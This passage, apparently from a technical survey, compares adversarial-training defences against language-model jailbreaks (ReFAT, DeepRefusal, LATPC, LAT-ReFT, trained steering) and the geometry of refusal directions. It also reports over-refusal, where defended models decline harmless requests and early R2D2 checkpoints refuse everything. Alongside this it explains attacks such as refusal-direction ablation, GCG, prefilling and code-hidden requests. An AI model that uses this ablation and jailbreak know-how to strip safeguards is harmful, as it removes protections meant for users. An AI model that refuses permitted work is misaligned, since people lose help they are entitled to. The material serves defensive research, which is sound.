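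On text attacks, ReFAT did better than LAT against PAIR but worse against GCG, AutoDAN and direct requests. Sheshadri and colleagues had released the LAT model, which was trained on different data. CAT used the same training data as ReFAT. On Llama-3, ReFAT did 4.6 points better than CAT against PAIR and 1.5 points worse against GCG. On Mistral and Gemma, it did better than CAT against both attacks.

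Yu and colleagues tried four values of p and four sets of layers for ReFAT but used the published settings for CAT and R2D2, which may favour ReFAT a little. The low over-refusal result is also somewhat less certain, because the 100 XSTest prompts in the test came from the same collection as the 150 in the training data.

Some GCG prompts still broke the ReFAT version of Llama-3. In the examples that Yu and colleagues give, the adversarial string made the model answer in Italian or in heavy slang. They suggest that the prompts used to compute the direction were too uniform, since the harmless ones were all in standard English, and that a more varied set would help, but they did not test this. *Refusal Direction is Universal Across Safety-Aligned Languages* (2025) gives a reason to doubt it. If one direction works for all the languages, adding more languages to the prompts would hardly change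 that direction, and the weakness may come from the model's training examples instead.

### One fixed direction at random places

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Surface Alignment*, introduced a similar method called DeepRefusal. It computes one refusal direction before training, by Arditi and colleagues' selection method, and uses it at every layer throughout. The removal is random:

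h′ = h − Q × M × (f·h)f

Q is 1 for a layer with probability p and otherwise 0, and M is 1 for a token with probability p and otherwise 0. With p = 0.5, a given token at a given layer loses its component along the refusal direction a quarter of the time. This applies to the answer's tokens as well as the prompt's. Layers where the direction isn't removed can write it back into the residual stream, so the model learns to recover its refusal after the direction has been removed. DeepRefusal also trains on examples in which a refusal follows the first 20 to 25 tokens of a harmful answer, to protect against prefilling.

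On Llama-3 8B, DeepRefusal cut the success rate of ablation from 92.5% to 0.2%, while LAT cut it only to 91.0%. Both methods cut the success rate of GCG from 24.0% to 2.0%. Harmful requests in five other languages, including Tamil and Chinese, succeeded 20% to 29% of the time before training and less than 1% after DeepRefusal. These were plain translations, with no GCG attack. DeepRefusal did less well on Llama-2 7B, where ablation still succeeded on 36.9% of requests, and on Mistral 7B, where an attack that hides the request in computer code succeeded on 73.5%. It also lowered Llama-3's MT-Bench score from 6.89 to 5.94, a larger drop than with any other defence in the comparison.

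The value of p sets the balance between robustness and over-refusal. These are the results for Llama-3:

| p | Positions ablated (%) | Ablation success (%) | GCG success (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 77.7 | 50.0 | 20.0 |
| 0.1 | 1 | 79.7 | 34.0 | 22.0 |
| 0.3 | 9 | 73.5 | 22.0 | 23.5 |
| 0.5 | 25 | 3.3 | 2.0 | 28.5 |
| 0.7 | 49 | 0.0 | 2.0 | 40.5 |
| 1 | 100 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 49.5 |

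Protection against ablation appears suddenly between p = 0.3 and p = 0.5. Above p = 0.5, protection hardly improves, and the model refuses many more harmless requests.

ReFAT uses a separate direction for each layer and recomputes all of them during training. Xie and colleagues tried each of these choices in their own method.

| DeepRefusal on Llama-3 8B | Ablation (%) | GCG (%) | Prefilling (%) | MT-Bench |
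|---|---|---|---|---|
| One fixed direction | 0.2 | 2.0 | 0.4 | 5.94 |
| A direction for each layer | 77.4 | 68.0 | 0.4 | 6.07 |
| Recomputed directions | 75.8 | 14.0 | 76.2 | 5.09 |
| One fixed direction, no harmful openings in training | 0.0 | 50.0 | 83.7 | 5.62 |

Xie and colleagues explain that recomputed directions were unstable and often failed the two tests for a refusal direction, which are that adding it causes refusals and removing it stops them. A rough calculation shows how sampling error could cause this. Suppose each entry of h varies between prompts with a standard deviation of 1. The difference between two averages of 32 prompts then has an error of about 0.25 per entry, and over 4,096 entries the error vector has a length of 0.25 × 64 = 16. If the true r also has length 16, the cosine similarity between r and its estimate is only about 0.7. With 128 prompts of each kind,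 the similarity rises to about 0.9. Real activations vary mostly along a few directions, so the actual error could be larger or smaller.

The comparison has two weaknesses. First, the version with recomputed directions also failed against prefilling, although training on harmful openings alone had cut the success rate of prefilling to 3.0%, so something else probably went wrong in that run. Second, the test attack removes one direction at every layer, which is exactly what the winning version trained against. The version with separate directions trained against something different, which might explain its 77.4% under ablation but not its 68.0% against GCG.

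Xie and colleagues tested DeepRefusal on Llama-3 against refusal directions constructed in three other ways. Attacks using these directions succeeded on 47% to 91% of requests before the training and on at most 1.3% afterwards.

### Removing only some of the entries

Yi, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Latent-space adversarial training with post-aware calibration for defending large language models*, argue that ReFAT wrongly treats all entries of the vector as equally important. Their method, LATPC, pairs harmful with harmless prompts and computes the difference in activations for each pair. It keeps the 30% of entries whose difference varies least across pairs, and subtracts 0.6 times the average difference in those entries.

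Suppose two pairs give differences of (3, 5, 1) and (3.2, −1, 1.2). The average is (3.1, 2, 1.1), and the second entry varies far more than the others. If the method keeps only the first and third entries, it subtracts 0.6 × (3.1, 0, 1.1) = (1.86, 0, 0.66) from the activations of harmful prompts. Low variance doesn't guarantee that an entry matters, though, because an entry whose difference is always 0.01 has almost no effect.

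LATPC also edits activations when the finished model is in use, to reduce over-refusal. At each layer, a linear classifier estimates the probability that a prompt is harmless but looks harmful:

P = σ(w·h + b)

If P is above a threshold close to zero, the program moves h along w just far enough to bring P down to the threshold, a step that a ReFAT model does not need. For example, if w has length 1, w·h + b = 2 and the threshold is 0.01, then P is 0.88 and h has to move by 6.6.

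The table shows Yi and colleagues' results on Llama-3 8B. The "adaptive" attack uses a prompt template that a random search adjusts to the model. Over-refusal is the share of 130 harmless but suspicious-looking requests that the model declined.

| Training | GCG (%) | PAIR (%) | Adaptive (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20.8 | 62.4 | 91.8 | 10.0 |
| Refusal training | 12.6 | 40.3 | 87.4 | 18.6 |
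| Untargeted LAT | 2.5 | 39.0 | 85.5 | 37.2 |
| Targeted LAT | 0.0 | 11.3 | 12.9 | 44.6 |
| ReFAT | 0.0 | 23.9 | 88.1 | 29.2 |
| LATPC | 0.6 | 17.0 | 13.8 | 26.2 |

Most of LATPC's large gain over ReFAT against the adaptive attack came from the edit at run time, not from the choice of entries. Without that edit, the attack succeeded on 67.9% of requests. On Mistral 7B, the edit instead raised the success rate from 10.7% to 26.4%. Yi and colleagues don't explain why a step meant to reduce refusals would block attacks on Llama-3. The edit reduced over-refusal on all three models in that test, for example from 83.1% to 45.0% on Mistral. Targeted LAT, which searches for its perturbations, was the most robust method against PAIR and the adaptive attack, but it also refused the most harmless requests.

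### Why the results disagree

Yi and colleagues also tested ReFAT. In both papers, it removed about 62% of PAIR's successes on Llama-3, but the results for the other two models differ.

| PAIR success rate, before → after ReFAT (%) | Yu and colleagues | Yi and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | 29.9 → 11.5 | 62.4 → 23.9 |
| Mistral 7B | 69.7 → 21.8 | 85.5 → 72.3 |
| Gemma 7B | 38.4 → 8.8 | 68.6 → 56.6 |

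The groups used different judges, but that would not easily turn a large improvement into a small one. Coalson and Hong (2026) left ReFAT out of their comparison in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models* because ReFAT has no official code and they could not reliably reproduce its results.

ReFAT did worse in a test by Brugere, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *INSEP*. They trained seven defences on eight models, with three random seeds each, and attacked each model with prefilling and with four methods that remove refusal from the weights. Their combined score multiplies resistance to the attacks by the quality of the answers and by the share of the MMLU score that the model kept. The untreated models averaged 0.469, LAT 0.517 and ReFAT 0.391. ReFAT scored below the untreated model on five of the eight. They conclude that this kind of training protects a model against the particular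 estimate of the direction used in training, and that an attacker can estimate another. Their own defence scored highest, but they ran the others at their published default settings, which may not suit every model.

ReFAT and DeepRefusal each do best against the kind of ablation they trained on, and each group found its own way of choosing the direction to be enough. Refusal probably depends on more than one direction, which would explain much of this disagreement. *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models* (2025) uses gradient descent to find sets of up to five perpendicular directions, any positive mixture of which controls refusal. The average difference between harmful and harmless prompts may also combine two separate things, harmfulness and refusal. In *LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* (2025), adding a direction for either one made Llama-3 decline harmless requests,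 but the two directions had opposite effects on a specially designed task.

In each of ten rounds, Coalson and Hong's training method uses gradient descent to find a direction that controls refusal in the current model, removes it along with all the earlier ones, and trains the model to refuse anyway. On Gemma-2 2B, attacks succeeded about five times as often when the training removed only the newest direction in each round. When Coalson and Hong removed all ten directions from the finished Llama-3 models, the attack success rate rose to 1% for the model trained with the full method and 97% for the one trained by removing only the newest direction. This suggests that the second model had only moved its refusal from one direction to the next.

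They tested six text jailbreaks on five models. Attacks succeeded on an average of 1.6% of requests with their method, 2.1% with LAT and 3.3% with DeepRefusal. The gap between their method and LAT could be due to chance. LAT's search did better against text jailbreaks than DeepRefusal's single direction, but DeepRefusal does better against ablation.

The refusals in the training data may also affect how much one direction matters. Labunets (2026), in *Refusal geometry reflects refusal training*, studied a model with about a billion weights and found that training on refusals that all begin the same way concentrates refusal in a few directions. Training on refusals with varied openings made refusal harder to remove by ablation.

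## Can the defence be reduced to a few directions?

The defence can be partly reduced to a few directions, at least for text classifiers. LAT-ReFT freezes a model's weights and confines what it learns from latent adversarial training (LAT) to one LoReFT edit at one layer. On a film-review classifier built from Llama-3.1 8B, it cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 97% to 15% while training only 0.0066% of the parameters. LAT on all the weights cut it to 2%. The edit also needed 64 directions, compared with the eight that *ReFT* used to train LLaMA-7B on commonsense reasoning.

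### Three places to store the training

The outer loop of adversarial training can adjust all the weights, a LoRA or an intervention on a frozen model.

Adversarial training often uses LoRA. Xhonneux and colleagues apply it to every linear layer, while Fu and Wang apply it only to the embedding matrix and the query and key matrices in attention. *Locket* (2025), which locks chosen features of a model, trains rank-64 adapters against perturbations of the embeddings and of layers 8, 16, 24 and 30, then merges the adapters for several features.

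A developer can also adjust the strength of a LoRA after training by using W + λBA instead of W + BA. *MixAT* tried this on Zephyr 7B. Values of λ between 0.5 and 1 gave good robustness with little loss of usefulness, and values above 1 made the model refuse too many harmless requests.

Training fewer parameters may even help when data is scarce. *Small Data, Big Noise* (Cohen, Simai and Shaham, 2026) trained the classifier DeBERTa-v3 on a small set of bank customers' questions, using one-step perturbations of the token embeddings. The model was tested on clean text and on text with replaced, deleted or swapped words. Compared with ordinary training, the perturbations raised accuracy by an average of 19.6 points with LoRA, 12.8 with bias-only tuning, 9.7 with adapters and 0.9 with full fine-tuning.

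Cohen and colleagues suggest that full fine-tuning overfits the perturbed examples. But LoRA gained 23.6 points on clean text alone, so plain LoRA's accuracy must have been low, and full fine-tuning may have had little room to improve. The test also used random noise, which is much weaker than an attacker's search.

### How LAT-ReFT trains

*Efficient LLM Adversarial Training via Low-Rank Defense and Circuit-Guided Surrogates* introduced LAT-ReFT for classifiers. Its researchers first fine-tuned a language model on up to 20,000 clean examples, with a small output layer that reads the last token's final representation and gives a score to each of two classes. They then froze the model and trained only the edit:

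minimise over R, W and b the average of [ L(x) + λ × (maximum over δ of L(x, δ)) ]

L(x) is the loss on the clean text, L(x, δ) is the loss with the perturbation, and λ, which here weights the adversarial part, is 1. The adversary adds δ to the activations at an attack layer. The LoReFT edit replaces h with h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh) at a defence layer, which is either the attack layer or a later one. The perturbation and the edit act only on a window of tokens at the end of the text, and the edit uses the same R, W and b for every token in the window.

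For Llama-3.1 8B on film reviews, the attack layer was 4, the defence layer was 8, and the window covered the last 20 tokens. Each training step runs as follows:

1. The program computes the loss on the clean text with the edit switched on.
2. It runs eight steps of projected gradient descent (PGD) to find a δ within the size limit that makes the classifier choose the wrong label. A pruned copy of the model does this work.
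3. It adds δ to the full model's activations at layer 4 and computes the loss again.
4. It updates R, W and b to lower the sum of the two losses.

At rank 64 the edit has 2 × 64 × 4,096 + 64 = 524,352 parameters.

### What a low-rank edit can correct

By the time the attack reaches the defence layer, a token arrives as h + δ instead of h. (Here δ is the disturbance at that layer, which earlier layers may have changed.) The edit turns it into

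Φ(h + δ) = h + δ + Rᵀ(Wh + Wδ + b − Rh − Rδ)

Subtracting the edited clean representation, Φ(h) = h + Rᵀ(Wh + b − Rh), leaves

Φ(h + δ) − Φ(h) = δ + Rᵀ(W − R)δ

Both h and b cancel. The disturbance δ has a part inside the subspace that the rows of R span, RᵀRδ, and a part perpendicular to it, δ_out = δ − RᵀRδ. Substituting these gives

Φ(h + δ) − Φ(h) = δ_out + RᵀWδ

The edit replaces the part of δ inside the subspace with Wδ, which can be zero. It cannot change δ_out, which passes through to the next layer.

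Setting W to zero would make Wδ zero, but it would also erase whatever the subspace normally stores. A useful W has to recover that information from directions that the adversary has not disturbed. For example, suppose that d = 3 and the first and third entries are always equal on ordinary text. With R = (1, 0, 0), W = (0, 0, 1) and b = 0, the edit overwrites the first entry with the third, so it leaves clean representations unchanged. If h = (2, 1, 2) and δ = (0.5, 0.3, 0), the edit changes the perturbed representation from (2.5, 1.3, 2) to (2, 1.3, 2), which removes the 0.5 but not the 0.3. If the adversary had also shifted the third entry by 0.5, the edit would have copied that error into the first.

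A random disturbance in 4,096 dimensions has only 64/4,096, or 1.6%, of its squared length inside a 64-dimensional subspace. Removing that part would shorten it by less than 1%. LAT-ReFT can therefore work only if the harmful part of an attack lies along relatively few directions, or if the edit can offset the rest. The edit can do this because W takes all of δ as input, including δ_out, and can write a signal into the subspace that counteracts δ_out's effect on the label. The training loss measures only the label, so either solution lowers it.

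The number of directions matters a great deal in practice. The table shows the results for Llama-3.1 8B on film reviews.

| Rank | Trained parameters (%) | Accuracy on clean text (%) | GCG success (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 0.0004 | 98 | 94 |
| 16 | 0.0017 | 97 | 87 |
| 32 | 0.0033 | 98 | 56 |
| 64 | 0.0066 | 98 | 15 |

At rank 4 the edit gives almost no protection, and the attack success rate was still falling steeply at rank 64, the highest rank tested. A higher-rank edit might close more of the gap to full LAT.

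Ordinary safety training seems to need fewer directions. *LoX* (2025) kept only the few strongest directions of the change that safety training made to a model's weights. Three directions were enough to bring the attack success rate to 0% for most of the models, though a Llama model trained on 65,600 examples needed six. The counts are not directly comparable, because LoX changes the model's weights while LAT-ReFT makes one edit at one layer, but they suggest that resisting an adversary takes more capacity than learning to refuse.

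### Why editing the last token is not enough

The classifier reads its label from the last token, so an edit there might seem sufficient. However, attention lets the last token gather information from all the earlier ones, and an attacker can disturb several of them. Theorem 1 gives a lower limit on what leaks through in the layer after the edit:

change at the last token ≥ leaked disturbance − effect of shifted attention weights − error left by the edit

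Suppose nine undefended tokens each carry the same disturbance of length 1, and the last token gives each of them an attention weight of 0.05. The leak is then 9 × 0.05 = 0.45, even if the edit restores the last token perfectly. If the attack shifts the attention weights, with an effect of 0.1, at least 0.35 still gets through. When that effect is larger than the leak, the lower bound is negative and the theorem gives no guarantee.

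Theorem 2 covers an edit that applies to every token the attacker disturbs. If it restores each token to within a distance e of its clean value, the change at the last token is at most

e × (B_V + M_V L_α (B_Q + n B_K))

B_Q, B_K and B_V limit the sizes of the query, key and value matrices, and M_V limits the length of the value vectors. L_α measures how sharply attention weights respond to changes, and n is the number of tokens in the window. With e = 0.1, n = 20, L_α = 0.1 and the other constants at 1, the limit is 0.1 × (1 + 0.1 × 21) = 0.31.

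The theorem assumes that the edit restores the tokens, but does not show that training can achieve this. The earlier derivation also gives a lower bound on e, because the edit cannot bring a token closer to its clean value than the length of δ_out.

The experiments agree with the theorems about the window. On Pythia-1.4B, widening it from one token to 20 cut GCG's success rate from 61% to 26%, with no loss of accuracy on clean text. GCG added ten tokens to the end of each review, so the longer window covered all of them. The window also helped against tokens elsewhere in the text:

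| Where GCG adds its tokens (Pythia-1.4B) | No defence (%) | LAT-ReFT (%) |
|---|---|---|
| At the end | 97 | 26 |
| 90% of the way through | 58 | 34 |
| At the start | 26 | 24 |

An edit in a late layer let through far more GCG attacks than one in an early or middle layer. The researchers attribute this to the attack's disturbance having already spread through many layers, which leaves a low-rank edit little chance to remove it.

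### A smaller model for the attack

The eight PGD steps take about two thirds of the computation in LAT, and training fewer parameters doesn't reduce that. LAT-ReFT therefore runs these steps on a surrogate, a copy of the model with some of its MLP neurons removed. The perturbation must also work on the full model, because otherwise it is no use for training the edit.

To choose the neurons, the program multiplies each neuron's activation by the gradient of the loss with respect to that activation, then sums the absolute values over a small set of clean examples. On one token, a neuron with an activation of 5 and a gradient of 0.01 scores 0.05, while a neuron with an activation of 0.5 and a gradient of 1 scores 0.5. The second matters more to the attack although it is less active. The program ranks the neurons of all layers together and removes those with the lowest scores.

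Theorem 3 supports this rule by showing that the strength the attack loses on the surrogate is at most proportional to the combined scores of the removed neurons. The proof assumes that the surrogate's gradient matches the full model's gradient on the remaining neurons, which is only approximately true.

| MLP neurons removed (Pythia-1.4B) | GCG success, film reviews (%) | GCG success, spam emails (%) |
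|---|---|---|
| None | 26 | 26 |
| 25% | 33 | 8 |
| 50% | 89 | 76 |
| 75% | 95 | – |

Removing a quarter of the neurons reduced the computation by about 20% on film reviews and lowered robustness by seven points. Removing half made the training nearly useless. On spam emails, the smaller surrogate produced a better defence than the full model. The researchers think pruning may have removed irrelevant neurons and given a cleaner search direction, but this is one result on one model.

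The defence depended on how the neurons were selected. GCG succeeded 95% of the time when a quarter of the neurons were removed at random. It succeeded 97% of the time, the same as with no defence, when the rule kept the neurons whose average activity differed most between the two classes.

### Results on classifiers

The table gives the main results on IMDB, a set of film reviews that the model labels as positive or negative. CAT, the embedding-space method, trained a rank-16 LoRA, while R2D2 and LAT trained all the weights. "Random tokens" is an attack that tries up to 500 random ten-token endings. The last column gives the number of arithmetic operations for one 512-token training example.

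| Model | Training | Clean accuracy (%) | Random tokens (%) | GCG (%) | Trained parameters (%) | Operations (trillions) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1 8B | None | 98 | 93 | 97 | – | – |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 8 | 58 | 100 | 3,750.4 |
| | LAT | 95 | 0 | 2 | 100 | 167.0 |
| | CAT | 98 | 1 | 8 | 0.5559 | 184.5 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 98 | 5 | 15 | 0.0066 | 139.8 |
| Qwen2.5 3B | None | 100 | 98 | 99 | – | – |
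| | R2D2 | 96 | 7 | 35 | 100 | 331.2 |
| | LAT | 95 | 6 | 10 | 100 | 66.4 |
| | CAT | 97 | 3 | 35 | 0.9608 | 75.9 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 98 | 38 | 26 | 0.0085 | 39.2 |
| Pythia-1.4B | None | 97 | 73 | 97 | – | – |
| | R2D2 | 100 | 5 | 19 | 100 | 161.7 |
| | LAT | 96 | 1 | 14 | 100 | 28.6 |
| | CAT | 98 | 4 | 19 | 0.9505 | 32.2 |
| | LAT-ReFT | 94 | 14 | 33 | 0.0203 | 19.6 |

On all three models, GCG attacks succeeded more often against LAT-ReFT than against LAT, by 13 to 19 percentage points. CAT may be the more useful comparison for most developers, because it also trains few parameters and was more robust than LAT-ReFT in every comparison except GCG on Qwen. Each attack success rate comes from only 100 examples, so gaps of a few points could be due to chance.

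The edit did worst on Qwen, where random-token endings still succeeded 38% of the time, compared with 6% for LAT. PGD trains the edit against disturbances that follow the gradient, and random endings disturb the model in more varied ways. The researchers also found that random endings seemed to exploit a bias towards labelling negative reviews as positive, which GCG had not fully exposed.

Two more tasks on Pythia-1.4B gave mixed results for LAT-ReFT. On spam emails, GCG succeeded 8% of the time against LAT-ReFT, 11% against R2D2 and 29% against LAT. When the task was to check whether two short strings match, as in a password test, GCG succeeded 52% of the time against LAT-ReFT, 88% against LAT and 4% against R2D2. The inputs in this second task were only 12 to 20 tokens long, so ten added tokens made up a large share of the text. Small shifts of the activations may imitate such a large change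 poorly, whereas R2D2 trains on real adversarial text.

### Where the savings come from

LAT-ReFT needed 29.6% fewer operations than LAT on average, but the reduction was 41% for Qwen, 31% for Pythia and only 16% for Llama, the largest model. The paper's formulas explain this difference. The table below counts operations in units of one forward pass of Llama on 512 tokens, which takes about 7.7 trillion operations.

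| Part of one training step, Llama-3.1 8B | LAT | LAT-ReFT |
|---|---|---|
| Forward passes in the attack | 8 | 8 |
| Backward passes in the attack, down to layer 4 | 6.75 | 6.75 |
| Other forward passes | 3 | 2 |
| Backward passes for the update | 4 | 1.44 |
| Total | 21.75 | 18.19 |

LAT-ReFT needs less computation for the update because it computes no gradients for the frozen weights and stops the backward pass at layer 8. The attack takes the same amount of computation in both methods and accounts for most of the total.

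The table's total for LAT-ReFT includes no saving from pruning, yet it matches the 139.8 trillion operations that the LAT-ReFT paper reports for Llama. With a quarter of the MLP neurons removed, the formula gives about 118 trillion, so probably either the Llama run attacked the full model or the estimate left out the pruning. Qwen's saving is large partly because LAT-ReFT attacked it at layer 18 of 36, while the LAT baseline attacked layer 8 and so had longer backward passes.

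Memory use fell much more than computation. LAT-ReFT lowered peak memory from 25.4 to 11.0 gigabytes on Pythia and from 56.4 to 14.8 on Qwen. Measured time per step fell by 31.8% on Pythia and 12.7% on Qwen. CAT also trained few parameters but used about as much memory as LAT, so this alone did not guarantee the saving.

### Chat models

The LAT-ReFT experiments cover only classifiers. The researchers expect the savings in computation to carry over to models that write open-ended answers, but they leave the robustness of those models to future work. They also did not test an attacker who knows which tokens and layer the edit protects. Chat models add a difficulty because the answer can run to hundreds of tokens after the last edited one. Vectors applied only to the prompt also steered Gemma-2 models less well on long prompts.

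Two other methods do protect chat models by editing the activations of a frozen model. In *SafeInt*, Wu, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained a LoReFT edit on the last prompt token at layer 12 of Vicuna 7B and Llama-2 7B, using text jailbreaks from GCG instead of latent perturbations. They first trained a classifier at each layer to distinguish jailbreaks, plain harmful requests and harmless requests. They then trained the edit so that the classifiers at later layers would label a jailbreak as a plain harmful request, which the model already refuses. A further loss kept the representations of plain harmful and harmless requests where they were.

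On Vicuna, the edit cut the success rate of GCG attacks from 90% to 0%, AutoDAN from 82% to 2% and PAIR from 54% to 2%, although only GCG attacks were used in training. The MT-Bench score fell from 5.21 to 5.09. When GCG and AutoDAN were run directly against the defended model, they succeeded on at most 6% of requests. Each test used only 50 requests. Editing the middle layers again worked better than editing later ones.

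This success with a single edited token is consistent with Theorem 1, which is about restoring the representation to its clean value. Wu, Chen and colleagues only need to shift the last token's representation far enough for the model to start refusing, even if the disturbance in the earlier tokens remains.

Chen, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Steering Beyond the Support*, come closer to LAT. They train a small network f that gives each activation a score, with higher scores for activations that lead to refusals. When the chat model runs, the program moves one token's activation uphill in 20 small steps:

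h ← h + η × (gradient of f at h)

Here η is the step size. In the inner loop, the adversary searches for 512 directions that change the model's behaviour when added to the activations of harmful requests the model would normally refuse. It favours directions that lead to places where f is nearly flat, because the edit is weakest there. The outer loop makes f steeper in those places and flatter around harmless requests. The training uses no examples of real jailbreaks.

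The table compares this with LAT and with circuit breakers, a method that trains a model so that its activations become meaningless when it starts a harmful answer. Harmfulness is the average StrongREJECT score over six jailbreaks.

| Model | Defence | Harmfulness (%) | Over-refusal (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3 8B | None | 14.9 | 7.4 |
| | Circuit breakers | 3.9 | 49.0 |
| | LAT | 5.1 | 38.4 |
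| | Trained steering | 4.0 | 16.6 |
| Mistral 7B | None | 59.7 | 1.7 |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.4 | 83.3 |
| | LAT | 6.7 | 32.3 |
| | Trained steering | 5.3 | 20.7 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | None | 33.3 | 4.6 |
| | Circuit breakers | 5.7 | 35.5 |
| | LAT | 5.8 | 28.3 |
| | Trained steering | 4.5 | 23.3 |

The steering method was slightly more robust than LAT on every model and refused fewer harmless requests. This second advantage may be partly due to its training data, which included 500 prompts from the same benchmark as the over-refusal test. When GCG could attack the defended Mistral model directly, its score rose from 7.1% to 12.6%, and to 15.5% when the attacker could also use the gradient of f. Its score on the undefended model was 63.3%.

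This defence uses far more than a few directions. For a model with d = 4,096, f has about 10.5 million parameters, 20 times as many as the LAT-ReFT edit. Most of this complexity may be unnecessary. Chen and colleagues also tried a linear edit on Mistral, applied in one step. GCG scored 8.1% against it, compared with 7.1% against f, and over-refusal was 23.8%, compared with 20.7%. A linear edit therefore nearly suffices, but it can still use a full 4,096-by-4,096 matrix, so the test doesn't show that a low-rank edit would be enough.

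Neither group tested prefilling, in which the attacker's words come after the edited token. Removing any of these edits restores the original, vulnerable model, so the edits can protect a model that its developer hosts, but not one whose weights are public.

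## What does this training change inside the model?

Robust training could spread refusal over more directions, strengthen the direction the model already uses, or move refusal to another layer. Results differ among studies of trained models' internals. LAT made refusal more concentrated in Llama-2 7B, while R2D2 left it about as concentrated as before but changed which layer controlled it best. Refusal clearly spread over more directions only when researchers varied the refusals in the training data or kept removing old directions during training.

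### Counting directions

To see how many directions separate harmful requests from harmless ones, a researcher can pair each harmful request with a harmless one and subtract the activations within each pair. Singular value decomposition (SVD) then finds the direction along which these differences have the largest total squared length, and repeats this among the directions perpendicular to those already found. Each direction is called a component, and its share is the fraction of the differences' total squared length that lies along it.

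Suppose d = 2 and two pairs give the differences (3, 1) and (3, −1). The first entries contribute 9 + 9 = 18 to the total squared length and the second entries contribute 1 + 1 = 2, so the first component, (1, 0), has a 90% share. Stable rank is the total divided by the largest component's contribution, which is 20/18 ≈ 1.11 here. If the differences were (2, 2) and (2, −2), each component would contribute 8, and the stable rank would be 2.

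In both cases the refusal direction is (1, 0), because the average difference points that way. Ablating it removes 90% of the squared length in the first case and 50% in the second. A low stable rank suggests that one direction accounts for most of the difference between the two kinds of request. It doesn't show that the model uses that direction to refuse, so researchers also run an ablation test.

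### LAT on Llama-2 7B

Abbas and colleagues compared Llama-2 7B Chat, which has ordinary safety tuning, with two versions trained further, one with embedding-space adversarial training and the other with untargeted LAT at layer 4. They computed each model's refusal direction at layer 14 from 100 pairs of requests. They then removed a direction at every layer and token and counted refusals on 520 harmful requests.

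| Llama-2 7B Chat | First component's share (%) | Second component's share (%) | Refusals without its own direction (%) | Refusals without the original model's direction (%) | Refusals without the LAT model's direction (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 49.4 | 4.8 | 20.4 | 20.4 | 10.8 |
| Embedding-space training | 43.8 | 4.8 | 38.1 | 24.0 | 13.7 |
| LAT | about 54 | about 20 | 16.9 | 25.8 | 16.9 |

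LAT makes the model's encoding of refusal more concentrated, as the paper itself reports. The first two components account for about 74% of the total, compared with 54% in the original model. An online summary of these experiments wrongly describes the encoding as more distributed, possibly because most of the increase is in the second component.

If Abbas and colleagues decomposed the raw differences, the training changes the stable rank only slightly, from about 2.0 in the original model to 2.3 with embedding-space training and 1.9 with LAT. However, they call the shares "variance" and do not say whether they subtracted the average difference first. If they did, the shares describe how requests vary around the refusal direction, and the stable ranks cannot be calculated from them.

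Abbas and colleagues conclude that LAT makes a model more vulnerable to the removal of its own direction. The evidence that it is more vulnerable than the original model is weak, because the confidence intervals for the LAT model (16.9%) and the original (20.4%) overlap. The embedding-trained model looks much more robust at 38.1%, but its figure falls to 13.7% when the LAT model's direction is removed instead. Its own direction was therefore a poor estimate of the one it depends on most. Testing a model only with its own direction can make it look more robust than it is.

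With the same direction removed from all three models, the LAT model refused most often, although its lead over the embedding-trained model could be due to chance. LAT seems to have made refusal slightly harder to suppress by removing a given direction, while making the best direction to remove easier to find. Layer 14 gave the most effective direction in all three models, so LAT did not move refusal to another layer. Abbas and colleagues did not test text jailbreaks, so their results do not link any of these changes to the robustness LAT is meant to provide.

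### R2D2 during training

In *Dynamic Adversarial Fine-Tuning Reorganizes Refusal Geometry*, Lan, Li and colleagues (2026) tracked refusal over 500 training steps in two copies of the Mistral 7B base model. They trained one on ordinary conversations and the other with R2D2, which updates its pool of adversarial prompts as the model changes. At five points, they searched all but the last fifth of the layers for the direction that best controlled refusal. They accepted only directions whose removal barely changed the model's output on harmless prompts.

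In the table, "saved" GCG attacks come from a single source model, and the researchers replayed them at every step. "New" attacks target the model from the step being tested. The reference is the first version that reliably refused harmful requests, at step 5 for ordinary training and step 30 for R2D2. Layer numbers start at 0.

| Step | Ordinary training: saved attacks (%) | R2D2: saved attacks (%) | R2D2: new attacks (%) | R2D2: harmless XSTest requests refused (%) | R2D2: layer of best direction |
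|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reference | 64.0 | 0.0 | – | 100.0 | 24 |
| 50 | 50.5 | 0.0 | 0.0 | 100.0 | 23 |
| 100 | 57.0 | 0.0 | – | 100.0 | 24 |
| 250 | 58.8 | 3.5 | 41.5 | 66.4 | 0 |
| 500 | 57.8 | 25.0 | 61.3 | 22.8 | 0 |

The model was robust early in training because it refused everything. At step 50 it gave no helpful answers to 60 ordinary requests. By step 500 it gave at least partly helpful answers to 87% of them, but new GCG attacks succeeded on 61.3% of harmful requests. Sheshadri and colleagues did not see this effect when they trained Llama-2 7B Chat with R2D2, so the result may depend on the starting model or the length of training.

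Lan and colleagues found that refusal did not spread out at any point in training. They stacked the average harmful-minus-harmless differences from every candidate layer and token position into a matrix, and one component always held at least 95% of the total, including in ordinary training. However, the rows of this matrix are layers and positions, not pairs of requests as in Abbas and colleagues' analysis, so the result cannot show whether different requests use different directions. Activations also tend to grow from layer to layer, so the later layers may dominate the total.

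Between steps 100 and 250, the best direction moved from layer 24 to the first layer. Its overall score fell from 1.84 to 1.13, mainly because adding it no longer pushed the activations of harmless prompts far towards those of harmful ones. Lan and colleagues note that directions in late layers could still separate harmful from harmless requests, but that removing them could now disturb harmless answers too much to pass the test. Refusal may therefore have become harder to separate from ordinary answering, rather than moving to the first layer.

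The amount of change does not explain the robustness either. By step 500, the leading directions had rotated by up to 53° with ordinary training and 43° with R2D2, yet the R2D2 model was more robust against saved attacks.

In the later R2D2 models, ablation had the opposite of its usual effect. At step 500, removing the best direction cut the success of saved attacks from 25.0% to 0.3% and raised refusals of harmless XSTest requests from 22.8% to 36.4%. Removing three directions at that layer raised those refusals to 96.8% and cut the share of ordinary requests that got at least partly helpful answers from 87% to 38%. The model needs these directions to answer normally, whatever they represent.

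Ablation can also break a model, as Yu and colleagues had warned. At step 50, removing three directions reduced refusals from 100% to zero, but every answer was empty or nonsensical. An ablation test therefore needs to measure the quality of the answers as well as the number of refusals.

### Why refusals share a direction

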